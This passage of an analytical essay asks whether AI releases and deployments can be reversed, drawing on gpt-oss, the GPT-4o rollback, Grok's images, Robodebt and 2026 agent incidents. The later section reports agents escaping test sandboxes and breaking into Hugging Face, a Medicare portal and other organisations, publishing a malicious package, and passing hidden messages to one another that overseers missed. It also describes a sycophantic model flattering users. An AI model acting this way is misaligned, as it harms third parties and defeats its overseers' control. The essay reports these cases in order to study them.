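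The company also asked whether gpt-oss would add much to what people could already download. SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation that tested the modified model, found that it scored about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's R1-0528, an open-weight model from China. Two more Chinese models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out during the testing, and OpenAI found them competitive with the modified gpt-oss in biology. OpenAI had not given any of these other models the same extra training, so the comparison probably overstated what gpt-oss would add.

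This was a better use of delay than simply waiting. OpenAI's experiments tested the model without its safety mechanisms, which a hosted trial may not do. They also gave OpenAI information before release that would have been useless afterwards.

The outside review is one reason to doubt that the results settled the matter. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the method under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had the right to approve what METR published. OpenAI limited the review to improvements it could make within 14 business days and didn't ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR made 17 recommendations and judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the six urgent ones. Outside reviewers made 22 recommendations in all, and OpenAI acted on 11.

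METR's remaining urgent request was for clear criteria for "High". OpenAI first replied that it used a holistic process, then that it had fixed its biology thresholds in advance, but it did not share them with METR. The thresholds matter because o3 had already beaten the experts in three of OpenAI's four biology tests, so the classification of later models might depend heavily on the fourth, which covers mistakes in published procedures. An earlier version of that test had overestimated performance, so METR had to ask for extra checks on it. Outsiders could see that gpt-oss had passed, but not what result would have made OpenAI withhold the weights.

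The tests also measured what an attacker could do in the summer of 2025, but the files will still exist when training methods have improved and computing is cheaper. METR noted that the assumed threat did not include a biology start-up that retrained the model heavily and then published the result. OpenAI warned that better tools or techniques could raise the scores substantially. The provider of a hosted model can test it again next year and withdraw it if the answer has changed, but OpenAI could not withdraw the gpt-oss files after a worrying result.

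### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Attackers can remove a model's habit of refusing, so a developer might instead try to keep the model from ever learning dangerous material by filtering that material out of the initial training text. An attacker would then have to add the missing knowledge rather than simply switch off refusals.

OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount it took from several other biological datasets. To see whether the halving made a difference, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model of similar general ability that was trained on the full amount. After both had received the same training to stop refusing, gpt-oss was about as good at biology as its general ability would predict, so the halving had apparently removed little of its biological ability.

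Wallace and colleagues suggested this might mean that attackers would gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology. But they also listed as a limitation that an attacker who put back the filtered documents might get better results than they did in their own tests. The comparison can't show which is right, because halving the general biology data is different from removing the most dangerous documents, and the two models differed in other ways.

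Stricter filtering has worked better in smaller models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on data without material relevant to biological threats. The filtered models resisted a large amount of later training on that material and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. But they could still use dangerous information when someone included it in the prompt.

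That exception matters for a model that can search the web. Wallace and colleagues attributed most of the improvement in their biology version to the removal of refusals and the use of a web browser. Filtering can limit the knowledge stored in a model, but it does less to limit what the model can look up and explain. It should help most with knowledge that is hard to find or that people learn mainly by practice. It would do less against hacking, because the harmful skill there is largely ordinary programming skill.

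A filter also has to be in place before training starts. A developer that discovers a problem in the final month can refuse to publish the model but would have to train it again to remove the knowledge properly. A 25-day postponement leaves time for testing but not for retraining. Regulators who want filtering need to ask for it long before the release decision.

### What still works after publication

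If a developer finds a danger too late, some control over the model remains, but it belongs mostly to other people.

Hosting sites can remove the copies that most people would find first, and they can do it on a large scale, as GitHub did when it removed 403 projects. A host can also act on its own judgement. In 2022, Hugging Face removed a model that a YouTuber had trained on hateful posts from 4chan. Removal affects mildly curious people who would have clicked on the first link, but not torrents, private copies or sites in countries where a removal request has no force. Hosts don't usually remove models because someone has stripped out their safety training. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under a search term for versions that no longer refuse requests.

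Cloud companies can decline to run a model, which matters more for larger models. The smaller gpt-oss model runs on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory, so anyone with a good laptop can run it without a cloud company. The larger one needs one specialised chip with 80 gigabytes. A model with 685 billion parameters needs several such chips, which many users would have to rent. An attacker retraining gpt-oss on the scale that OpenAI simulated might also have to buy a million dollars' worth of computing time. A cloud company could notice an order of that size, but one that only rents out machines may not know which model a customer is running.

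Commercial hosts also drop models for ordinary reasons. OpenRouter's page for *WizardLM-2 8x22B (nitro)*, one version of the model Microsoft withdrew, lists no company currently serving it. People who relied on that service would have had to switch to another model or run the files themselves. Lack of interest may restrict access to an old model more than its developer's withdrawal did.

Governments can influence businesses through procurement, licences and the threat of penalties. An American company may stop using a Chinese open-weight model because its lawyers object, even though the files still work. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* warns companies with export-control obligations that how they interact with such a model can itself put them at risk of violating the rules. Such pressure can greatly reduce lawful use but does little to stop criminals, so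 a restriction imposed after release may take the model away from only the more responsible users.

Export controls restrict what may leave a country. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give foreigners access to two new hosted models. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it disabled the models for all its customers, as Khawam (2026) recounted in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. The order worked because Anthropic held the only usable copies. The publisher of an open-weight model couldn't disable the copies other people had downloaded. Khawam thinks that developers lose control on publication, and that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

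The clearest of these points comes before publication. In July 2026 Trivium China Podcast's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments* discussed reports that Chinese regulators were talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about tighter export controls, possibly including limits on sending model weights abroad. By October a formal proposal was alarming foreign companies that depended on Chinese models. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, read the proposal as a sign that Beijing could stop the flow of models abroad, though it wasn't doing so yet.

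Such a ban would keep the next version in China, but foreign users would still have the versions they already hold. This would give China real power over anyone who needs regular improvements. A firm whose product is built on a Chinese model, for example, might fall behind its competitors within a year. The ban would not affect someone who wants an old model for a single harmful purpose.

### When newer models overtake it

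A developer might reply that a mistaken release won't matter for long. According to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss, without comparable evaluations. By July 2026, US government evaluators had rated GLM-5.2, a newer Chinese open-weight model, as comparable overall to an American one released about six months earlier. An attacker choosing a model today would probably pick something newer than gpt-oss, so even recalling every copy of gpt-oss would now prevent little harm.

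This reply works only if the newer model is also open-weight. A better hosted model is of little use to someone if its provider would notice and stop what they are doing. The old model also remains as capable as it was, and people can connect it to new tools, run it on cheaper computers and train it further. Özcan and colleagues reported that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without its safeguards had already appeared.

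Comparing each release only with the one before can also hide a large total increase in risk. Suppose each new open-weight model scores 4 points above the best earlier one on some dangerous skill, and everyone agrees that a jump of 20 points would be unacceptable. Five releases in a row would add up to 20 points, yet each would pass as a small step. Wallace and colleagues warned of this problem in their own reasoning and advised developers to consider a model's total risk as well as its marginal risk. Under that approach, an old release matters less only because later irreversible releases have raised the level for everyone.

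A release becomes less dangerous when defences improve. If a model can find a flaw in widely used software, most of the danger from that flaw ends once users have installed a fix, even though every copy of the model survives. Similarly, Özcan and colleagues want companies that make DNA to order to screen requests more rigorously, which would hinder someone with dangerous instructions whichever model had supplied them. Such measures take time to put in place, and for a model that nobody can recall, the weeks before publication are the defenders' last chance to prepare before attackers have it too.

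## Are decisions that look reversible reversed in practice?

The provider of a hosted model can withdraw it from everyone at once, which Meta, Microsoft and Runway could not do. The strong form of the rule relies on such reversals to correct the bad decisions it lets through. But the harm continues until somebody notices the mistake, decides to act and carries out the reversal. Companies have often done this within days for hosted models. Two governments that automated welfare payment decisions took years, although a clerk could have cancelled any one of those decisions in minutes.

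### An update that flattered people

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and made it sycophantic, or too ready to flatter people and agree with them. VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports that it had supported delusions and destructive ideas. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day, and by Sunday the problem was clear. That night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives in every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new faults.

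OpenAI had kept the old version, could replace the model for everybody, and needed no one's permission. Few organisations will be in a better position to correct a mistake. Even so, it had missed a chance to prevent this one when some expert testers said before the launch that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and it went ahead because its other tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it.

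The users' approval was weak evidence because people tend to like flattery, so a trial that measures approval will favour flattery instead of catching it. The training had a similar weakness because OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI later concluded that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial separately, might have caused the problem in combination.

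The rollback could not help anyone who had already acted on the model's advice, such as a person who had resigned from a job after being told the idea was brilliant. OpenAI did not estimate how many people this affected, but said it had come to recognise how many people used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

OpenAI then promised more checks before future launches. Behaviour problems could block a launch even when the evidence was a tester's impression and the metrics looked good, and in some cases volunteers would try a version first. Under the strong form of the rule, a fast rollback should have made such checks unnecessary, but OpenAI evidently still thought they were needed after carrying one out.

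### Taking GPT-4o away

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Some users protested angrily. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes in which a user said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. On 8 August OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, promised that Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o, and said OpenAI would watch usage when deciding for how long (post reproduced in Willison 2025). By 12 August all paying users had it back as a standard option. VentureBeat reported that Altman pledged "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever removed it again.

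On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. According to OpenAI (2026), only 0.1% of users chose the model each day by then, and the company had tried to give newer models some of the warmth that people missed. Even so, 0.1% is 100,000 people for every 100 million users. Developers could still use the model through OpenAI's paid API. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users were already building their own versions.

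In August OpenAI easily reversed its withdrawal of a model, because it still had the model and wanted to keep its subscribers. By February it had less to gain from bringing the model back, and the remaining users couldn't restore it to ChatGPT themselves. A provider's control over a hosted model lets it correct a bad release, but also lets it end a service that people want, which is a risk that holders of open-weight models don't face.

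### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of a new model: Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and was for general use, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later the US government issued the export-control order described earlier. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5.21 pm Washington time. Anthropic announced the same day that it was disabling both models for everyone, though Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) dates the suspension a day later.

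Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. The government's order reached Anthropic within three days of the launch, so a provider can withdraw a hosted model worldwide quickly if a government tells it to.

Whether the withdrawal protected anyone is less clear. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that eight other models could produce the same demonstration, including an older and smaller Claude model, two OpenAI models and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. An attacker who lost access to Fable 5 could have switched to one of those. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this finding, but marginal risk matters when withdrawing a model, just as it does when releasing one.

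Restoring access took much longer than removing it. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the order. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the government had spent the time working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests.

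The restored service was slightly different because Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique in Amazon's report. The classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

Some customers also came away with lasting doubts about relying on American models. The European Union had negotiated for weeks to get access to Mythos and lost it within days of Anthropic's offer, according to Chatham House. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable model is back*, argued that the damage could not be undone, because companies now knew it might be unwise to rely on American models for anything essential. He wrote that many more American firms were talking about open models, the most capable of which were Chinese. These firms may not switch, but if they do, an order meant to keep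 a dangerous capability under control will have moved them to models that nobody can withdraw.

### The images Grok made

People could use Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), directly on the social network X. On 31 December 2025 Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Users soon found that Grok would also undress real women and children in photographs, The Decoder reported. X first restricted the feature on 8 January and tightened the restrictions the following week.

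By then Grok had produced images on a scale that no individual forger could match. The New York Times (2026) counted more than 4.4 million in nine days and conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of them contained sexualised imagery of women. That is about 200,000 a day, so each day before X acted added to the harm. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images of men, women or children over 11 days. Its sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, which is already far too many, and it extrapolated from these to a total of about 23,000, which is therefore a rough estimate.

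The restrictions on X had some effect. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that the share of images showing people in minimal clothing, mostly women, fell from about half in its late December sample to below 10% by 13–14 January. But Grok's own website and app would still make more explicit pictures than X allowed. Reuters later found that Grok still produced sexualised images even when users said the people in them had not consented, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*.

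X had reversed its decision on the feature, but it could not undo the effects of the images already in circulation. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still on X on 15 January. Where X had removed a post, people with a direct link could sometimes still open the picture. Anyone could also have saved a copy in the meantime, and a woman whose colleagues have seen such a picture of her can't make them forget it.

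Closing one service may also leave demand for such pictures intact. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) examined a forum where people ask others to make sexual images of a named person. After Congress passed the Take It Down Act, a 2025 US law against publishing such images without consent, the forum's requests section received about 3,294 more posts than statistically estimated without the law. The increase had faded by about 19 May. The evidence for the increase is fairly weak, because the test compared only ten cases and a result this extreme would occur by chance one time in ten. Still, the results show no sign that the law reduced demand.

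Regulators opened investigations quickly but were slow to reach decisions. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced a formal investigation on 26 January. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom (2026), had opened its own that month and nine months later had not decided whether X broke the law. Ofcom could not investigate images made on the separate Grok service, because British online safety law only partly covers chatbots. After talking to Ofcom, the company restricted that service, first blocking images of real people in revealing clothing and later blocking pornography for users in Britain. Ofcom got these changes by persuasion, which works only while the company cooperates.

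### Capabilities that outlast access

A provider that closes a hosted model stops people from sending it new requests, but they keep the replies they have already collected. Developers who saved many requests and replies can still use them to train their own model to give similar replies, a process called distillation that doesn't require the original model's weights.

In March 2023 researchers at Stanford University used one of OpenAI's hosted models to generate 52,000 examples of instructions and responses, for less than 500 dollars, and trained the smallest version of Meta's LLaMA on them. The resulting model, Alpaca, followed instructions much better than LLaMA did. OpenAI shut down the hosted model in January 2024, but the 52,000 examples were already public and other developers had trained models on them.

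At that scale, a model can be distilled during a very short release. Someone collecting 52,000 replies in the three days before the suspension of Fable 5 would have needed about 12 a minute, which a simple program can manage. Training on a set that small could give another model a style or a narrow skill, but probably not most of what a leading model can do. Larger collections may transfer more. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to gather more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. A provider can ban such accounts when it finds them, but it can't take back the exchanges they have already collected.

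Safeguards limit what a distiller can collect, because a model that refuses to explain how to attack a power grid gives the distiller no examples to copy. They do less to protect general abilities such as programming or planning, which the model also shows in harmless answers. The developer of the copy can then use those abilities for other purposes without the original provider's monitoring.

Theft of the weights is worse, because the thief gets the whole model. In January 2024 a compressed copy of a model from the French company Mistral appeared on Hugging Face. Mistral had shared the model with early customers, and its chief executive said an employee of one of them had leaked it. After such a leak, the developer of a hosted model can't recall the copies, just as Meta couldn't recall LLaMA after the torrent.

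Shutting a model down doesn't remove the risk of theft while the provider keeps the files. Anthropic could restore Fable 5 only because it had kept them. Deleting every copy of a dangerous model would prevent later theft, but the provider could no longer reverse the shutdown.

### Robodebt

From 2015 the Australian government used simple arithmetic, without machine learning, to claim back welfare payments in a scheme known as Robodebt. It compared the income people had reported each fortnight with the yearly total held by the tax office. If the two didn't match and the person couldn't explain why, a program divided the yearly total evenly across the fortnights and treated the result as actual income.

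This method fails for anyone whose earnings vary. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefit for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Tax office records show A$26,000 for the year. Averaged over 26 fortnights, that is A$1,000 each, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefit. To contest such a debt, people had to find payslips that might be several years old. Officials had previously done much of that checking themselves. By late 2016 the government was sending about 20,000 letters a week, roughly as many as it had once sent in a year.

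Before the scheme began, lawyers in the government's social services department had advised in 2014 that averaging income in this way would not be lawful without new legislation. By the end of 2016 recipients were publicly sharing stories of false debts, and in 2017 a tribunal member began ruling that averaged debts had no legal basis. An appeal would have brought the question before a higher court, but the government didn't appeal. It went on raising such debts until November 2019, when it stopped relying on averaging alone and conceded a test case in the Federal Court.

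When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, the judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Refunds had begun in July 2020. The settlement added A$112 million before legal costs were deducted, or less than A$300 for each person who had paid. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

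Returning the money years later did not undo all the harm. Some people had borrowed to pay debts they didn't owe, or had lost a tax refund they needed for rent. A royal commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, reported in 2023. It heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

### The Dutch childcare benefits

For years, the Dutch tax authority treated minor errors as grounds for reclaiming all of a family's childcare benefits. If a family received €10,000 and couldn't prove that it had paid the last €200 of its own share, the authority could demand the whole €10,000 back. Officials also labelled parents as fraudsters on little evidence and refused them ordinary repayment plans.

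From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a program that learned from past cases to score childcare benefit applications for the risk of error or fraud. Not having Dutch nationality could raise the score. According to Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines*, an official reviewed the high-scoring applications without being told why the program had picked them. The reviewer was meant to be a safeguard but couldn't tell whether nationality had affected the choice. The Dutch privacy regulator fined the authority €2.75 million that year for its unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data.

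An internal legal adviser wrote in March 2017 that the authority had acted wrongly towards a group of parents and should compensate them. Her managers didn't follow her advice, and Parliament learned of the memo only in 2020. The National Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against public bodies, criticised the authority's treatment of the same group in August 2017. Parents who went to court usually lost, because the highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing repayments until October 2019. A parliamentary committee called the results an unprecedented injustice in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month.

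The government's compensation scheme covers benefits from 2005 to 2019. By 2025 almost 70,000 parents had applied, and officials had recognised more than 40,000 of them as victims. Reconstructing each family's earlier finances to work out its losses took so long that the government promised every recognised victim at least €30,000. For 40,000 people, that minimum alone comes to €1.2 billion. Many parents who asked for their files received pages that were largely blacked out.

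Money could not restore the homes, jobs or marriages people had lost. Statistics Netherlands found that authorities had placed more than a thousand children of affected parents outside their homes. It also found in 2022 that these parents faced child protection measures no more often than similar families did, so the scandal may not have caused those placements. That uncertainty is hard to resolve because a parent can't easily prove what would have happened without the debt.

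### What correction needs

The table counts the time from the harmful or contested decision, and separates deciding to reverse it from doing so.

| Decision | Time to notice | Time to decide | Time to reverse | What stayed lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | About 3 days from the start of the rollout | Hours | About a day | The effects of advice people had followed |
| Removal of GPT-4o, August 2025 | Within a day | About a day | 5 days after removal, for all paying users | Little, until the retirement in February 2026 |
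| Release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | At most 3 days | Within the same 3 days | Hours | Work that customers had begun with the models |
| Suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Immediately | 14 days for some US organisations, 18 in general | Fable 5 returned a day after the decision | 19 days of use, and some customers' confidence |
| Grok's image feature, December 2025 | Within days | 8 days to the first restrictions, about 2 weeks to wider ones | Quickly on X, more slowly on Grok's own service | Control of the images, and the victims' privacy |
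| Robodebt, from 2015 | Inside government, before it began; in public, by late 2016 | About 3 years after the public complaints | Refunds began 8 months after the halt | Years of hardship, health and lives |
| Dutch childcare benefits, 2005–2019 | By 2017 at the latest | 2 to 3 years more | Still assessing claims in 2025 | Homes, jobs and relationships |

In Australia and the Netherlands, stopping the system was quick compared with deciding to stop it and repairing the damage. Each of those took years, and the delay in deciding left much more to repair. A simple estimate of the harm is the rate at which a system does damage multiplied by the time until somebody stops it. Australia's Robodebt reached 433,000 people in a little over four years, or roughly 8,000 a month, so stopping it a year earlier would have spared about 100,000 people.

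Problems were easiest to detect when the people affected could compare their experiences in public, as ChatGPT's users did within hours. A woman whose photograph somebody has altered may not know that the new version exists. The welfare recipients knew something was wrong with their own letters, but each letter looked like an isolated dispute. Only the agency that had made the mistake could see all the cases together.

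Someone also needs the authority to stop the whole system, not just one decision. OpenAI had that authority over its own model, and the US government had it over Anthropic's. An Australian tribunal could cancel one person's debt while the program went on creating thousands more. Ofcom had power over X but not over most uses of Grok outside X, although the same company ran both.

An organisation's willingness to reverse a decision depends largely on whether it would lose by doing so. OpenAI risked losing subscribers if it kept the flattering update, and again if it refused to bring GPT-4o back. The Australian government had counted on more than A$1 billion of savings from Robodebt, so admitting the error meant giving up those savings and refunding the money it had collected. Correction is therefore likely to be slowest where a system earns or saves money for the organisation that controls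 it and harms people with little influence over that organisation.

Finally, reversing a decision requires a working earlier state to return to. OpenAI had the previous GPT-4o, and Anthropic still had an older model it could send its customers to. Australia's records showed who had paid what, so it could return the money, but not the years people had lost. The Dutch government often lacked a usable record of what families had lost. Once somebody has shared an image, there is no earlier state to restore.

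Gans's model gives a rough idea of how much these conditions matter. His limit for full adoption of a reversible technology, 0.49 in the earlier example, assumed a planner that always notices harm and stops. Let q be the chance that the planner does both in time. The limit then becomes

μ ≤ (1 + δ)b / [d + δb + δ(1 − q)(d − b)]

If q = 0.1 in the same example, as with a government that rarely acts on what it hears, the limit falls to about 0.34, barely above the one third that applies when the planner can learn nothing. The limit falls because the planner can hardly count on anyone switching the technology off, even though doing so is as easy as before.

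An organisation can create some of these conditions in advance. It can keep the previous version, record what each decision changed, and give someone outside the project the power to stop it. Willingness to reverse a decision is harder to arrange, and without it an organisation may also fail to detect the problem. An agency that would have to refund wrongly collected money has a reason not to ask whether the collection was lawful. In Australia, the department's own lawyers had advised that averaging was unlawful before the first averaged debt went out.

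## Can a large deployment of autonomous agents be undone?

A company that runs thousands of agents can usually switch them off within hours, as withdrawals of hosted models suggest. But switching them off doesn't undo what they have done, and the company may no longer be able to do the work without them. An agent can cause irreversible harm on its first day with a single act, such as publishing a private file, while dependence usually takes years to build up. Several incidents in 2026 show the harm that single acts can cause. The evidence about dependence is mostly models and arguments, with a few measurements.

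### Single acts

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safeguards reduced. It meant to keep the agents off the internet, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face while looking for answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the agents' first use of Hugging Face's own servers to Saturday 11 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that the company had detected the intrusion earlier that week. Its staff closed the way in, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen access keys and found no sign that anyone had altered the public models. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model that had done most of the damage (OpenAI 2026).

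Hugging Face could repair its servers, but it could not make everything the agents had read secret again. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of the company's servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and copied some private test data into a public dataset. The company could make a stolen password useless by changing it, but anyone with a copy of the private code can still read it.

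OpenAI had already tried one rollback, and it failed. Since May, agents in its training runs had been leaving messages for one another in a shared software store. An internal team saw some of this in late May, and a security alert went off on 27 June, but the staff on duty decided they didn't need to stop the test. When the store crashed on 4 July, engineers rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted the hacking tests. By 8 July the agents had a new message board. The engineers had restored the store but had not changed the models or the tasks that led the agents to misuse it.

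OpenAI learned that it was responsible for the attack on Hugging Face when it asked the company to revoke some credentials that had already been revoked, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026). OpenAI commissioned an independent review from the research groups METR and Redwood Research, but asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The account of the missed warnings therefore comes mainly from OpenAI.

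OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its records of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The models had been told that the test machines had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left the machines connected.

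In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from one organisation and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public library of Python software. The library's security system removed the package after about an hour, but by then it had run on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into the company's systems. Removing the package did not undo its effects on machines that had already run it. In the remaining run, an unreleased model broke into an application and stopped after working out that its target was real. Anthropic halted all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it first saw signs of the problem, and began helping the organisations repair the damage.

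In the third case, which did not begin as a hacking test, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI later told the government that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file, according to an email quoted in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patients' records, deleted data or kept a way back in. Australia's prime minister also reported no sign of a wider compromise, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Probably little of importance was lost, but finding no evidence is less reassuring when investigators start looking months later, because organisations often delete detailed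 records of activity after a while.

The table shows how long discovery took in each case, counted from the intrusion.

| Intrusion | Affected organisation noticed | Developer noticed | Developer told the organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | Within 5 days | 9 days | By day 10 |
| Three organisations in Anthropic's tests, from April | The two that Anthropic first reached had not noticed | 3 to 4 months for the earliest | 3 days after noticing |
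| Medicare portal, June | Not until OpenAI told it | At most 54 days | 83 days |

Hugging Face had to detect a large, noisy attack, with more than 17,000 recorded events. The quieter intrusions came to light only because the developers went back through old records. In Australia, OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the problem and at least another 29 to tell the agency that ran the portal. It emailed a public inbox for security tips, where staff first saw the message about a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after the email was sent. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed its own delay to "validating and investigating the facts". A later government review recommended compulsory reporting of such incidents within set deadlines, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale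 pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*.

All of these cases happened in internal tests, not in large-scale deployments to customers. The companies' engineers could stop the tests at any time, so the strong form of the rule would have let the tests proceed without delay. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what happened in its tests. That is plausible, but it is the company's own judgement, and a rule that applies only to public deployment would not cover internal testing, when models run with the fewest safeguards.

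Mythos 5's package also shows a weakness in letting agents take reversible actions freely and sending irreversible ones to a reviewer. Early in the run, the model wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet connection was real. It then wrongly concluded that everything was a simulation. An approval system that relied on the agent's description would have classed the publication as harmless, so something outside the agent has to check whether an action affects the real world.

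Such acts become more likely as the number of runs grows. Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. At that rate, a trial of 1,000 runs would have about a 4% chance of showing at least one intrusion, while a million runs would produce about 43. The rate is a poor guide to agents in ordinary use, because Anthropic was asking its models to hack and four of the six runs hit the same organisation. But the calculation shows why a limited trial gives weak protection against rare acts that nobody can undo, even though it is a good way to find common harms.

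### When each step is reversible

Suppose an insurer employs 40 people to assess claims and starts using agents for the simple ones. It dismisses nobody but stops replacing people who leave, and ten leave each year. New assessors learn from experienced ones, and each experienced assessor can train one newcomer a year. After two years the insurer has 20 assessors and could get back to 40 within a year. After three years it has ten and would need two years to get back to 40. After four it has none, and it can rebuild the team only by hiring from competitors, which may have let their own teams shrink too.

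Other people adjust in the meantime. The software supplier drops the screens that human assessors used, and the insurer rewrites its procedures around the agents. Rivals start paying claims within a day, so customers come to expect it. An official would be right to class any one of these steps as reversible, but by the fourth year nobody can reverse them all together at a bearable cost and in time to be useful.

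Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, models a loss of this kind. Let z, between 0 and 1, be people's ability to deal with unfamiliar problems. Let s, also between 0 and 1, be how much they still diagnose and experiment for themselves. Ability changes over time according to

dz/dt = k·s·z^γ·(1 − z) − f·(1 − s)·z

The first term is the ability gained through practice, at a rate set by k, and the second is the ability lost through lack of practice, at a rate set by f. Battu assumes that γ is greater than 1, so practice builds less ability when little is left, because learners then have few mentors, as happened at the insurer.

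In Battu's illustration, γ is 2, k is four times f, and s is 0.85 without AI, so ability settles at about 0.95. Full use of an AI that does people's thinking for them cuts s to 0.25, and ability starts falling towards zero. If the organisation removes the AI while ability is still above about 0.05, practice brings it back. Below that point, ability keeps falling even without the AI, and recovery needs extra training. If a completely unused skill would halve in two years, ability would take nearly 15 years of full use to fall that far. An organisation would have lost most of its ability long before then, so it might find withdrawal unbearable even though the loss is still recoverable in the model.

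Battu did not estimate any of these numbers from data. The tipping point also depends on γ. If γ were below 1, ability would recover gradually from any level. If an AI system made people consider more possibilities instead of giving them an answer, s would rise and their ability would grow.

People can do worse after losing a tool than if they had never had it, and researchers have measured this part of the process. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4 as an aid for mathematics practice with nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school pupils. Pupils with an ordinary chat version did 48% better in practice than pupils who never had it, but 17% worse in a later exam without it. A version that gave teacher-designed hints largely avoided this harm, which supports Battu's claim that the design of the system matters.

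A study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland suggests that skilled workers can lose ability too. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that the doctors performed without AI before and after their clinics introduced it. The share in which they found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or the workload may explain some of the drop. Neither study tested whether the lost skill came back with practice, so the model's tipping point remains a prediction.

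Suppliers and rivals can also lock a firm in. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026), a firm can install an AI system fully now, run a pilot, or wait. The firm can't recover the cost of full installation, and the installed system captures only part of any later improvement in AI. How much it captures depends on how easily the firm can replace the system's components, which Tewari calls modularity. A pilot costs less and teaches the firm something it can use later.

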